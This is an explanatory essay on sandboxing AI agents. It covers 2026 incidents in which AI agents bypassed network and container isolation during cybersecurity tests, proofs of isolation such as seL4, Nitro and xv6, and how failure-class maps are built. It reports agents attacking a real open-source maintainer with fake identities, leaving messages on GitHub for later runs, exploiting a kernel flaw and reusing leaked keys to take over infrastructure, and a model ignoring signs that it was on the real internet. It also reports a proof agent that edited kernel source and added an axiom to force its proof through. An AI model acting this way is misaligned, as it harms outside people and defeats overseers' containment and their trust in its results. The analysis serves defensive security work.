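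Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Trying to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox before the tests began would probably have revealed the mistake. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since improved its monitoring and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

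The incidents also show that a model's own judgement can add little protection when the sandbox boundary is open. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything was simulated. The later assessment revised that view, finding that Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself in the original test carried on in most of its reruns.

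### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to target real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

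In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. An agent also left messages on the public code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. GitHub thus connected separate runs, much as the package proxy had connected OpenAI's agents.

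The institute's security team noticed the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, when monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

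AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to, and the virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems. The fault was in the policy, which permitted more than the institute intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's misconfiguration from the institute's deliberate choice.

A list of permitted websites might not have solved the problem, because the agent submitted its malicious code to GitHub, which is also an obvious place to download tools. The institute would have needed to allow downloads from the site while blocking submissions. It is now building finer network controls into these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run, and will require a justification for any internet access.

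### Errors in the enforcing code

In other cases, operators chose the right settings and the software failed to apply them. SecurityWeek describes two flaws in the network filter of Claude Code. One caused the sandbox to allow all outgoing traffic when a user chose the setting meant to block it. An update fixed this in November 2025. A researcher named Guan found the other flaw, in which the filter and the operating system could interpret the same address differently, so the computer could connect to a forbidden destination after the filter had approved the address as a permitted one. This flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available in October 2025.

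OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that Docker's microVM sandbox applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to name lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Lookups can carry information to outsiders, so an agent could leak data even if the virtual machine isolated it perfectly.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) attributes a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to poor isolation in the part of the sandbox that runs JavaScript. If a user asked Codex to process a malicious code repository, the repository's code could escape the sandbox and run with the user's permissions.

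Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a commercial product whose firewall runs on the host, where code inside the microVM cannot modify or disable it. An agent could still exploit a mistake in how the firewall interprets requests, like the one Guan found. Outside testing is one way to look for such mistakes. Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escapes from its sandbox during a two-week programme that began in August.

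The kernel is another part of the enforcing code that can fail. On July 19, OpenAI's agents found that a machine running the package proxy had a recently published Linux kernel vulnerability. They adapted an existing exploit, broke out of one of the proxy's containers and took full control of the machine. From there they could move to other connected systems. In a separate run that day, agents recovered secret keys that earlier agents had left in the proxy's cache and used them to become administrators again. They then changed OpenAI's cloud settings in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

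Unusual activity on July 19 triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover the whole incident and then begin rebuilding the affected cluster. The kernel vulnerability was public, so a prompt update might have removed it if a patch was available. A microVM around the proxy would also have helped, because the same exploit would have given the agents control of the guest's kernel rather than the host's.

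### What the failures imply for other sandboxes

A bypass proves that the particular sandbox in which it occurred can be bypassed. Concluding the same of every sandbox requires a further premise, such as that every sandbox must contact some service with an exploitable flaw. The incidents do not establish that premise. An agent in a microVM with no network connection and no shared folder could not have used OpenAI's package proxy, Irregular's open network or the internet access that AISI provided. It might still find a flaw in the hypervisor, but none of these incidents shows that it would.

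The incidents are also a skewed sample. Companies publish reports when something goes wrong and have little to report when a sandbox holds. The most serious cases came from tests in which agents had instructions to attack computers and the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. That makes an escape less likely, but it does not repair the proxy, so an agent that tried could still get out.

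The evidence is much stronger for the narrower conclusion that a sandbox inherits the weaknesses of whatever it can contact and that operators often misjudge those weaknesses. OpenAI knew on July 5 that agents had taken over its proxy. It fixed the faults it had found, but agents got through the proxy again three days later. Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about whether a network was closed, which is far easier to check than whether a proxy has an undiscovered flaw. The problem also extends beyond laboratories' own tests, since Cohen and colleagues reproduced escapes in coding tools.

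OpenAI concluded that operators should never assume any single control is fully robust, and that several independent controls should protect each objective. The benefit depends on that independence. If two controls each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together only 0.01% of the time. The limits on OpenAI's containers were not independent of its proxy's security, because they made an exception for the proxy, so a flaw in the proxy was enough to defeat them.

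Removing a service prevents the agent from exploiting that service's flaws, but it also makes the agent less useful. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls slowed its research. Most operators will therefore keep some services, and they will need evidence about the security of each service and of the container or microVM around the agent.

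## What a proof of isolation covers

A machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence an operator can have about a container, a microVM or a service. It covers every action that its model can express, including ones nobody has thought of, while testers can only try attacks that they or their tools come up with. This makes a proof the best reply to the claim that every sandbox has a bypass. But it applies to a real sandbox only as far as the model matches that sandbox, and every model leaves something out.

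### How a refinement proof works

Most proofs about kernels and hypervisors show *refinement*, which means that a detailed implementation does only what a simpler specification permits. In the microVM example, software on the host handles the agent's requests to read and change files in the project folder. A specification could treat the folder as a table of file names and contents. Each request reads one entry, changes one entry or fails, and affects nothing else on the host. The real code is far more complicated, because it has to interpret file paths, follow links and call the host's kernel. A refinement proof connects the two in four steps:

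1. The authors define when a state of the code *matches* a state of the specification. Here, the files in the folder must have the contents listed in the table, and the sharing code must have changed no other file.
2. They prove that the starting states match.
3. They prove that from any pair of matching states, every step the code can take corresponds to a step the specification permits, and that the states still match afterwards.
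4. They prove that the specification itself obeys the policy.

By induction, the code never does anything the specification forbids, however many requests the agent makes. The third step reveals unknown bypasses. If some strange file name made the code write outside the folder, the specification would have no corresponding step, and nobody could complete the proof. Nobody has to think of that name in advance, because the proof covers all names at once.

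A program called a proof assistant checks every inference, so a reader mainly has to examine the theorem's statement and assumptions. Undecidability does not rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns one particular program.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only the most basic functions and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers finished a proof of *functional correctness*: the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. This rules out buffer overflows and similar errors, because the specification permits none of the behaviour they cause. An early paper on the proof, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler translated the code correctly. On some processors, a further proof now covers the compiled program too, according to the seL4 project.

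Other proofs show that the kernel prevents a program from changing data without authorisation (*integrity*) and from learning other programs' information without authorisation (*confidentiality*). Both guarantees depend on how the designer sets up the system. For example, the integrity theorem does not isolate two programs that have write access to each other.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of boot code that the proofs assume are correct. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled, that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly, and that no device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly. Some processors have hardware that restricts this access, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* notes that no verified version of the kernel takes that hardware into account.

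The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, an assumption the project acknowledges is false. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which include storage inside the kernel and exclude timing. Sison (2026) describes work to add timing protection to the proofs. Hardware limits what that work can achieve. Earlier tests found that x86 and Arm processors had no way to clear some of their internal state, so some timing channels could not be closed.

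In more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, while the project has found small defects in every class of unverified code. In July, seL4 (2026) disclosed two of these defects that also affected verified versions of the kernel. One let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system through a fault in cache management. The other could let one program overwrite another program's processor register. Neither contradicted a theorem, because the proofs assumed that cache management and the switching of registers between programs were correct.

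The same release fixed a more serious flaw in the kernel's unverified support for virtual machines on x86-64 processors. A hostile virtual machine, working with a hostile monitor, could run its own code inside the kernel. An operator running microVMs on seL4 with such a processor would have relied on a feature that the proof did not cover. For version 17.0.0, the seL4 project audited code that the proofs do not cover, and Anthropic reported some of the problems the project fixed.

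### A verified hypervisor in the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used similar methods on a hypervisor. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component that controls access to each virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor must go through it, so a bug elsewhere should not expose a customer's data. AWS announced the engine in December 2025. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, it is now available on all AWS cloud machines with Graviton5 processors.

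*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes two theorems that the AWS team proved. Under the integrity theorem, operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other unaffected. Under the confidentiality theorem, an observer cannot distinguish two runs that differ only in one machine's private data, except through information the design deliberately releases. A proof can cover all pairs of runs, which a monitor cannot do because it observes only one run.

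AWS's proofs so far cover only part of one component of Nitro, which Saidi calls the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. In a 2026 talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the models and proofs at about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 in the announcement. The proofs cover the main calls for creating, running and removing virtual machines, along with power management and some error handling. The team still has to verify the management of physical devices and the virtual interrupt controller. The component is written in Rust, and the proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS says it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

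### A kernel proof written by AI agents

Proofs on this scale have required so much expert labour that few systems have them, but AI is changing that. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Anthropic's Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed for verification. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The two researchers planned the approach in detail, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

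The theorem concerns the exact compiled files, running on a detailed model of the processor. It therefore covers boot code, assembly code, direct memory access by devices and power failures. The seL4 proofs rely on assumptions about several of these instead. The theorem also covers a simple sandbox, in which no program that a user runs, however hostile, can corrupt the kernel or change any file, except through files that it inherits already open.

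To prove this, the researchers treated the program as a source of arbitrary instructions. For each possible instruction, the proof shows that the program either stays within its own memory and privileges or hands control to the kernel at a known point. While working through every case, they unexpectedly found that an ordinary program could put a processor core to sleep, which was harmless because interrupts stay enabled. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash the kernel, and one bug in the official model of the processor.

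The AI agents sometimes tried to get around a difficult proof. An agent working on one step in the file system changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would go through. On another attempt, it added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. The researchers caught the first change because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy of xv6, and the second because an automatic report listed every axiom the final theorem relied on. The statement the agent was trying to prove was false because of a bug in another part of the kernel. Fixing the bug made the proof possible.

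Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not prove that one process cannot leak data to another, or that the system keeps making progress. Their theorem also depends on the proof checker and the hardware model. Still, the project took two researchers and their agents about three months, which suggests that the effort required for a proof will soon be a weaker reason for leaving a sandbox unverified.

### Proofs about a single kind of flaw

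An easier kind of proof rules out one type of error in one piece of code. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) describes COBALT, a tool that looks for arithmetic errors in C and C++ programs. Computers store many numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result too large to fit wraps around to a small one. A program can then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it.

COBALT translates the calculation into a logical formula and gives it to an automatic solver, which either finds input values that cause the error or proves that none exist. For example, if a program uses 32-bit numbers to calculate the space needed for *n* items of 16 bytes each, the solver finds values of *n* that cause an overflow. If the program first checks that *n* is at most 2²⁸ − 1, the solver proves that no overflow can occur, because the largest possible result is 2³² − 16, which fits in 32 bits.

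The proof covers even less than this description suggests, because Blain's formulas represent only short extracts of code reduced to their arithmetic. They may leave out checks elsewhere in the program or the effects of the compiler. A clean result rules out an overflow in that extract, but not a wrong setting or a leaky proxy.

Blain wrote the paper in response to reports in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had escaped from a sandbox during a test in which it was asked to try. Blain argues that a scan beforehand could have revealed the flaw if it was arithmetic. Anthropic had not disclosed the type of flaw, and Blain treats the arithmetic explanation as unverified. The paper's four case studies, which include NASA flight software and an encryption library, show that the tool can find real errors, but none involves a sandbox.

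### Containment Verification

The proofs about seL4, Nitro and xv6 concern software beneath the agent. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) instead verifies the agent's framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. The proof requires no assumptions about the model's intentions or abilities. It represents the model as a *havoc oracle*, a procedure that can return any value of a fixed type called Action, and the framework must obey the policy whichever value it returns.

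The theorem is a refinement result. Suppose the framework is in state *s*, receives action *a*, produces an external event *e* and moves to state *s′*. The policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is true if that step is permitted. The specification has its own states *t*, events *f* and policy Φ, and the symbol ~ means that two states or two events match. Both systems must have some response to every action. The theorem then has four conditions:

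1. Φ holds at every step of the specification, for every sequence of actions.
2. The starting states match: *t*₀ ~ *s*₀.
3. If *t* ~ *s* and the framework can respond to *a* with event *e* and new state *s′*, then the specification can respond to *a* with some event *f* and new state *t′* such that *f* ~ *e* and *t′* ~ *s′*.
4. For any such pair of matching steps, Φ(*t*, *a*, *f*, *t′*) implies Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*).

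The conclusion is that, for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on,

Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds for every *i* ≥ 0.

The framework never produces a forbidden event, whatever the model outputs. The proof builds a run of the specification with the same actions as the real run. Condition 1 ensures that the specification's run is safe, and condition 4 then ensures that the real run is safe too.

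Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with an interface that accepts four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read only files inside its workspace, call only tools on an allowlist, and take at most a fixed number of steps. If the model requests anything else, the framework does nothing. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then used Dafny to translate the verified code into Python.

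The trusted base excludes the model but includes the written policy, the definitions of matching states and events, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of unverified code that passes the model's actions to the framework. The result also depends on *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. A direct network connection, a bug in Python or a flaw in the kernel would violate this assumption.

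Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, so the framework's guarantee depends on the sandbox's isolation. That isolation is most of what an operator wants from a sandbox. They describe production sandboxes as audited rather than formally verified, which is true of the ones they name, such as Docker and Firecracker. The Nitro proofs show that formal proofs are also possible for the layer beneath the framework.

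### A safety condition that was always true

Moon and Varshney used Claude models to write the specifications and proofs, then ran three automatic checks to reject poor ones. The first check confirmed that the text was valid Dafny. The second removed most of the proof's content and required the verifier to reject what remained. In the third, a model introduced a plausible mistake into the proof, and the verifier had to reject the altered version.

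One specification, for an agent that retrieves documents, passed all three checks and the final verification even though its safety condition ruled nothing out. The agent's important effects did not correspond to the fields in a standard template, and the AI model left one field blank instead of using it to record the agent's equivalent effect. The safety condition applied to everything in that field, so it was always true because the field was always empty. In the same way, "every file the agent read was in the workspace" is true of a log that never records any reading.

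This happened when the model could see the framework's code while writing the safety condition. When the researchers hid the code, the model adapted the template and produced a condition with real content. They suggest adding a check that each safety condition applies to something that can occur. The sample is only four runs on two agents, but it shows that a person still has to check what a verified condition means, because a proof checker establishes only that the condition follows from the definitions.

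### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in other verified software. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), examined three research systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on results. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

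The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected each system to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Most came from a mistaken assumption about something just outside the proof, such as how the operating system would deliver a message. The researchers then built a tool to test the boundary between what was proved and what was assumed, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

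The systems were prototypes from an earlier period of verification research, so the number of bugs found in them does not predict how many a verified sandbox would have today. But the two flaws that affected verified versions of seL4 in 2026 were also in code the proofs had assumed to be correct. Moon and Varshney modelled their proof on IronFleet, one of the three systems in the 2017 study, and their framework has the same kind of unverified connecting code.

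### Narrow interfaces and general shells

A typed interface helps because each kind of action has a limited effect that a specification can describe. If an action means "read the file at this path", the framework can check that the path is in the workspace. A command shell also has a single kind of action, "run this command", but the command can be any program, so its effects can be anything the computer allows. A proof about the framework would then show only that the agent used the shell, which the policy permitted. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then no stronger than the shell's own.

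Narrow interfaces also make exhaustive checking practical. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. If a skill declares 10 permissions, each call either uses one of them or falls outside the list, which makes 11 possibilities. There are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences of eight calls, few enough for a computer to check them all. Longer sequences need a different argument.

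A fixed list of permitted actions can be too rigid for some work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires an agent to supply a proof with each tool call. In the paper's example, an agent booking travel has a budget of €2,000 and must prove that each booking, including fees, stays within it. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof fails. The agent can choose any plan it can prove acceptable. The operator must still trust the Airlock and the descriptions of what each tool does, and the Airlock must isolate the agent so that the agent has no other way to act.

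A coding agent still needs a shell. The xv6 result suggests putting the verified boundary beneath the shell. That theorem covers every possible program because it describes what any instruction can do to the rest of the system, regardless of the program's purpose. A microVM offers a similar boundary.

### The microVM example

For the developer's coding agent, a proof about the hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor could show that nothing the agent runs can reach the host's memory. A refinement proof about the sharing code could show that no request reads or changes a file outside the project folder. Together they would support the claim that the agent cannot access other host files, if the processor and the host's kernel behave as specified and the developer has shared only that folder. The assumption about the kernel is a large one, because the sharing code relies on an ordinary desktop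 kernel that has no such proof. The existing proofs would not cover a typical PC either, because Nitro runs on AWS's own servers and seL4's support for virtual machines on x86-64 processors is unverified.

A proof about the network filter could show that the agent can contact only the package proxy. That could have remained true throughout OpenAI's incident, because the agents got out through the proxy. To exclude this route, the proof would also have to cover the proxy, which is much easier if the proxy does very little. For example, the proxy might accept only a package's name and version, and return either that package from a fixed collection or an error. Its specification would then have no step that contacts the internet or lets one agent's request change what another receives. A proof that the code refines this specification would exclude both the escape route and the message board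 that OpenAI's agents created.

Keeping the project's contents secret is harder. If an outsider can see which packages the agent requests, an attempt to prove confidentiality will fail, because two runs with different secrets can produce different requests. The designers would learn about this channel from the failed attempt, before they deployed the sandbox. Serving packages from a local collection would hide the requests from outsiders, but the proof would still not cover timing unless the model included it.

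None of these proofs covers the developer's editor, which may run a file that the agent was allowed to change. In Moon and Varshney's terms, effect exclusivity then fails. The developer could restore it by running the editor and build tools inside the microVM too. Alternatively, the agent could work on a separate copy of the project that host programs cannot read, with trusted software transferring changes only after the developer approves them. A proof could establish that the software transfers no change without approval, but not that the developer reads the changes carefully.

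## How maps of documented failure classes are made

Few operators have a proof for any layer of their sandbox, and even a developer with a verified hypervisor needs other evidence about the editor. Many operators rely on a failure-class map. Its makers collect cases, decide what counts as one case, group the cases by cause, attach a defence or test to each group, and revise the map as new cases appear. Each step involves choices, so two teams starting from the same incidents can produce very different maps.

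### Early studies of operating systems

The method dates from the 1970s, when analysts tried to secure operating systems by attacking them and patching the flaws they found. They kept finding more, so two American projects looked for patterns in the flaws. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes both projects. The RISOS project (Research in Secured Operating Systems) documented 17 flaws in three operating systems and sorted them into seven categories. One category was incomplete checking of the values a program receives. Another, "exploitable logic error", could include almost any flaw that didn't fit the other six.

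The Protection Analysis project recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems. According to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later taxonomy of software errors, the project aimed to turn such errors into patterns that anyone could use to search for more, even without knowing about security. The researchers began with ten categories and later reorganised them into four. They never managed to automate the search properly. They never published the full collection of errors, and it no longer exists, so nobody can check how well the four categories fit it.

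Landwehr and colleagues had the more modest aim of leaving a readable record. They documented 50 flaws and classified each by how it entered the system, when it entered and where it was. Of the 50, 22 entered while people were setting requirements or designing the system. They warn against using such counts to decide, for example, to spend more on design reviews, because their cases are not a representative sample. They chose flaws that were already public, relatively old and clear enough to classify. About a third were in Unix, but that does not show that Unix was less secure than other systems. Systems were usually missing from the list because people had tested them less thoroughly or documented their flaws less openly.

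Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted vulnerability classification to work as it does in biology, where two animals of the same species always belong in the same group. They showed that each of two flaws could be classified in several ways under the RISOS scheme, the Protection Analysis scheme and a later one.

A recent flaw in six coding assistants can be classified in more than one way. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes how a malicious code repository can include a link, a file name that leads to another file. The name looks like part of the project, but an assistant that writes to it changes a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer. In Landwehr and colleagues' categories, this is a validation error, because the assistant did not properly check where the name led. It is also an aliasing error,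 because one file had two names and checking one did not protect the other. Someone studying the user's part in the attack might blame the approval prompt, which in some assistants showed only the harmless name. Each classification suggests a different repair: checking the destination, forbidding links, or showing the real destination in the prompt.

### Collecting and counting cases

A map can start from the CVE catalogue, but the catalogue covers only some kinds of failure. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise the organisations that assign entries to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not to do so when an authorised user makes a well-documented change to the defaults. A developer's mistake of sharing a whole home directory would therefore probably not get a CVE entry, although it could do as much harm as a flaw in the sharing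 code.

A new failure may also lack a CVE entry for a while. Cohen and colleagues list seven findings in their series on sandbox escapes, but give a CVE number for only one. Two more were waiting for a number, although the vendors had already fixed the flaws. A map made only from the CVE catalogue at that point would have missed most of the series.

Other sources fill some of these gaps. Incident reports cover wrong settings and overly broad policies, as the reports on the July 2026 cases did, but only if an organisation notices the failure and publishes an account. Red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, can find failures before they do harm. Research papers can measure how common a weakness is, as the study of 1,709 command denylists did.

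The makers of a map must also decide what counts as one case. One of the seven findings by Cohen and colleagues affected three products, so counting each affected product would give nine cases. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classifies 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, which is open source, while Microsoft cites an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in it. One figure counts advisories and the other counts vulnerabilities found in an audit, so the difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

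The CVE rules suggest considering whether vendors could fix two problems independently. That test would split some well-known cases. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a flaw in how coding agents load plugins, add-ons that extend what an agent can do. A user could lock a plugin to a reviewed version, but the agents did not confirm that they had loaded that version, so an attacker could substitute another. The AIR researchers who found the flaw gave it one name, but one of the four agents failed through a different mechanism from the others, and each vendor needed to release its own fix.

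Research papers need a counting rule too. Rashidi counted *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* as one work because they had the same fourteen authors and nearly identical descriptions.

### Choosing the cause

Most bypasses have more than one cause, so grouping them by cause takes judgement. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports an escape from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could run in a virtual machine on a user's Mac. Researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel to gain administrator rights inside it. Cowork had shared the Mac's entire file system with the virtual machine, where only its administrator could see it. The agent could then read and change files far outside the folder the user had connected.

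If the makers of a map class this as a kernel flaw, the defence is to update the kernel. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI objected that this part of the kernel regularly produces similar flaws, so the next one would reopen the route. If they class it as excessive sharing, the defence is to share only the connected folder. That defence would still work after an agent took over the guest's kernel, so it protects against undiscovered kernel flaws.

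In *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop (1999) proposed breaking each vulnerability into small parts called primitive conditions. The Cowork escape needed at least three: the agent could reach the faulty part of the kernel, the fault gave it administrator rights, and an administrator could see the whole Mac. Removing any one of them would have stopped this attack. Bishop hypothesized that removing such conditions also prevents unknown vulnerabilities, which is a reason for mapmakers to prefer causes that many different bypasses share.

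A shared cause can be too broad to test, though. Rashidi identifies four root causes behind current research. One is that a system checks an authorisation once and then trusts it forever. This covers a permission that outlives its task, a file that changes after a check, and the plugin flaw that AIR found. A class this broad makes a map look complete, but a developer cannot run a single test for whether anything in a system is trusted for too long. RISOS's category for logic errors had the same weakness, because a catch-all category makes any map complete by definition but doesn't tell a tester where to look.

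Narrow classes are easier to test. For example, a tester can directly check whether an agent loads a plugin without confirming its version. But a map of such classes needs a row for almost every feature of every product. The benchmark paper *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) cites surveys that catalogued over 200 weaknesses in the software around containers. One compromise is to use broad causes as headings and list narrow tests under them.

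Some makers start from possible attacks instead of past ones. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) describes threats by who acts, which path they use, which boundary they cross and what they affect. A map made this way can include an attack that nobody has documented, such as an agent leaking a secret through its choice of packages, but only if its makers think of it. The paper also includes a threat that involves no attack on the software, in which a decision-maker treats a narrow experiment as proof that a system is safe to deploy.

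### Attaching a defence or a test

A defence must be tested to show that it works, and the test must be able to fail. The test's makers can check this by running it against an unprotected system. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) did this with 74 attacks on the software around a coding agent. All 74 succeeded without a defence, so a blocked attack in a later run was evidence that the defence had worked.

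An allowlist of commands and destinations blocked 8 of the 74 attacks, and a sandbox around the agent's commands blocked 18. The sandbox stopped none of the 8 attacks in which the agent planted a file that the developer later ran outside the sandbox. A map with a separate row for each class would show this gap, which the overall score hides.

The makers also need a way to record how good the evidence is. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examines 30 design decisions in the software that connects a model to its tools. For each decision, it states a rule that should always hold, the unusual cases that could break it, and a test. It splits the rules into 83 clauses and labels 56 Tested, 12 Believed and 15 Open. For a rule about every case, "Tested" means the author found no counterexample among the cases tried. "Believed" means the claim rests on reasoning or partial testing. "Open"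 means the question is unresolved or the author's own software broke the rule.

When Joshi applied a checklist of the 30 decisions to the same software, 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. The labels are easy to misread, because an item whose main clause was labelled "Tested" could still fail on another part. Joshi also built the software and was its only assessor. Even so, the labels are more informative than a tick, because they show where the evidence is weak.

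### Three current maps

Cohen and colleagues, Rashidi, and Microsoft have each published a map that someone securing a coding agent might consult. Microsoft announced the second version of its map in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* in June 2026, and the other two maps appeared in July.

| Map | What one entry is | Source | Purpose | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
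| Cohen and colleagues | A finding that the team reproduced | The team's own research on four coding agents | To show vendors and buyers where sandbox boundaries fail | Flaws in kernels, hypervisors and network filters |
| Rashidi | A research paper | 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 | To organise research and find gaps in it | Failures that no paper has studied |
| Microsoft | A kind of failure | Interviews and threat modelling, then a year of red-team exercises | To help teams examine their own systems | In its announcement, the number of cases behind each kind |

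Cohen and colleagues sort their seven findings into four failure modes. In the first, a denylist fails to cover everything the operating system can do. In the second, project settings are executable code, which a program outside the sandbox runs. In the third, an allowlist approves a command by name without checking what its options can make it do. In the fourth, the agent can contact a privileged background service that runs outside the sandbox. Four of the seven findings belong to the second mode and one to each of the others. That distribution reflects what one team looked for in four products, and the team's employer sells software that monitors how other programs use files written by agents.

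Rashidi assigns each of the 39 papers to one of 17 categories according to its main mechanism, such as isolation or access control. Eight categories contain a single paper. One is network control, even though the agents in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and AISI's tests all reached outsiders through the network. The number of papers in a category therefore shows how much researchers have studied a subject, which can differ greatly from how often it causes failures. Rashidi excluded work on prompt injection that did not involve the layer where an agent's actions take effect. The survey's list of papers and categories is public, so readers can change a classification and recalculate the totals.

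Microsoft based the first version of its taxonomy, published in April 2025, largely on interviews and on predictions about possible threats. A year of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some predictions, refuted others and revealed failures that the first version had not predicted, and Microsoft added seven categories. One covers instructions hidden in images or screen layouts, which can mislead an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Another covers material that an attacker introduces early in a long session to influence the agent's later decisions, without any single step looking suspicious. Most of the new categories concern how someone gains influence over an agent, so they are of little help in judging how much damage the agent could then do from inside a microVM. Microsoft describes the taxonomy as a threat modelling tool, not a compliance checklist.

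These differences affect where someone would look up a particular failure. The escape through OpenAI's package proxy would probably fit Cohen and colleagues' fourth mode, since the proxy was a service with more access than the agent had. In Rashidi's survey, the closest category is network control. None of Microsoft's seven new categories describes it well.

### How publication shapes a map

People can document only the failures that someone looked for. Rashidi describes the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, which had a category for coding agents with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as named targets. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three. The rules excluded attacks that required an agent to run in an unsafe mode or without permission checks, so the contest documented flaws in three popular products in ordinary use. A product that was not a target could have had just as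 many flaws.

A map also depends on what researchers can inspect. They can read the code of an open-source agent, but may have to infer how a closed one works from its behaviour. Surveys also exclude some studies. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) includes only attack studies that released code, data or other material for readers to inspect, and acknowledges that a gap in its map may therefore reflect this choice rather than a lack of research.

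Vendors also influence what becomes public. At Pwn2Own, the judges ruled that several successful or attempted attacks on Claude Code and Codex used vulnerabilities that someone had already reported to the vendor, so vendors can know about failures that outsiders have not yet read about. Vendors disagree about what counts as a failure. After researchers reported the link flaw, Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it, and Amazon and Cursor issued CVE entries. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the edit, although current versions of Claude Code check where links lead.

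In *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), Christey and Martin criticised the use of vulnerability databases to produce statistics. Christey, who worked on the CVE catalogue, told eWeek that the most common mistake was to ignore the bias in the original data. A failure class with ten cases on a map is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than a class with one, because the ten may have been easier to find or publish.

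### A map for the microVM example

The map below is for the developer's sandbox in the running example. It lists a documented case for each class and uses Joshi's labels in the last column. The labels apply if the developer has set up the defences and spent a few days testing them.

| Failure class | Documented case | Assumption that failed | Defence in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
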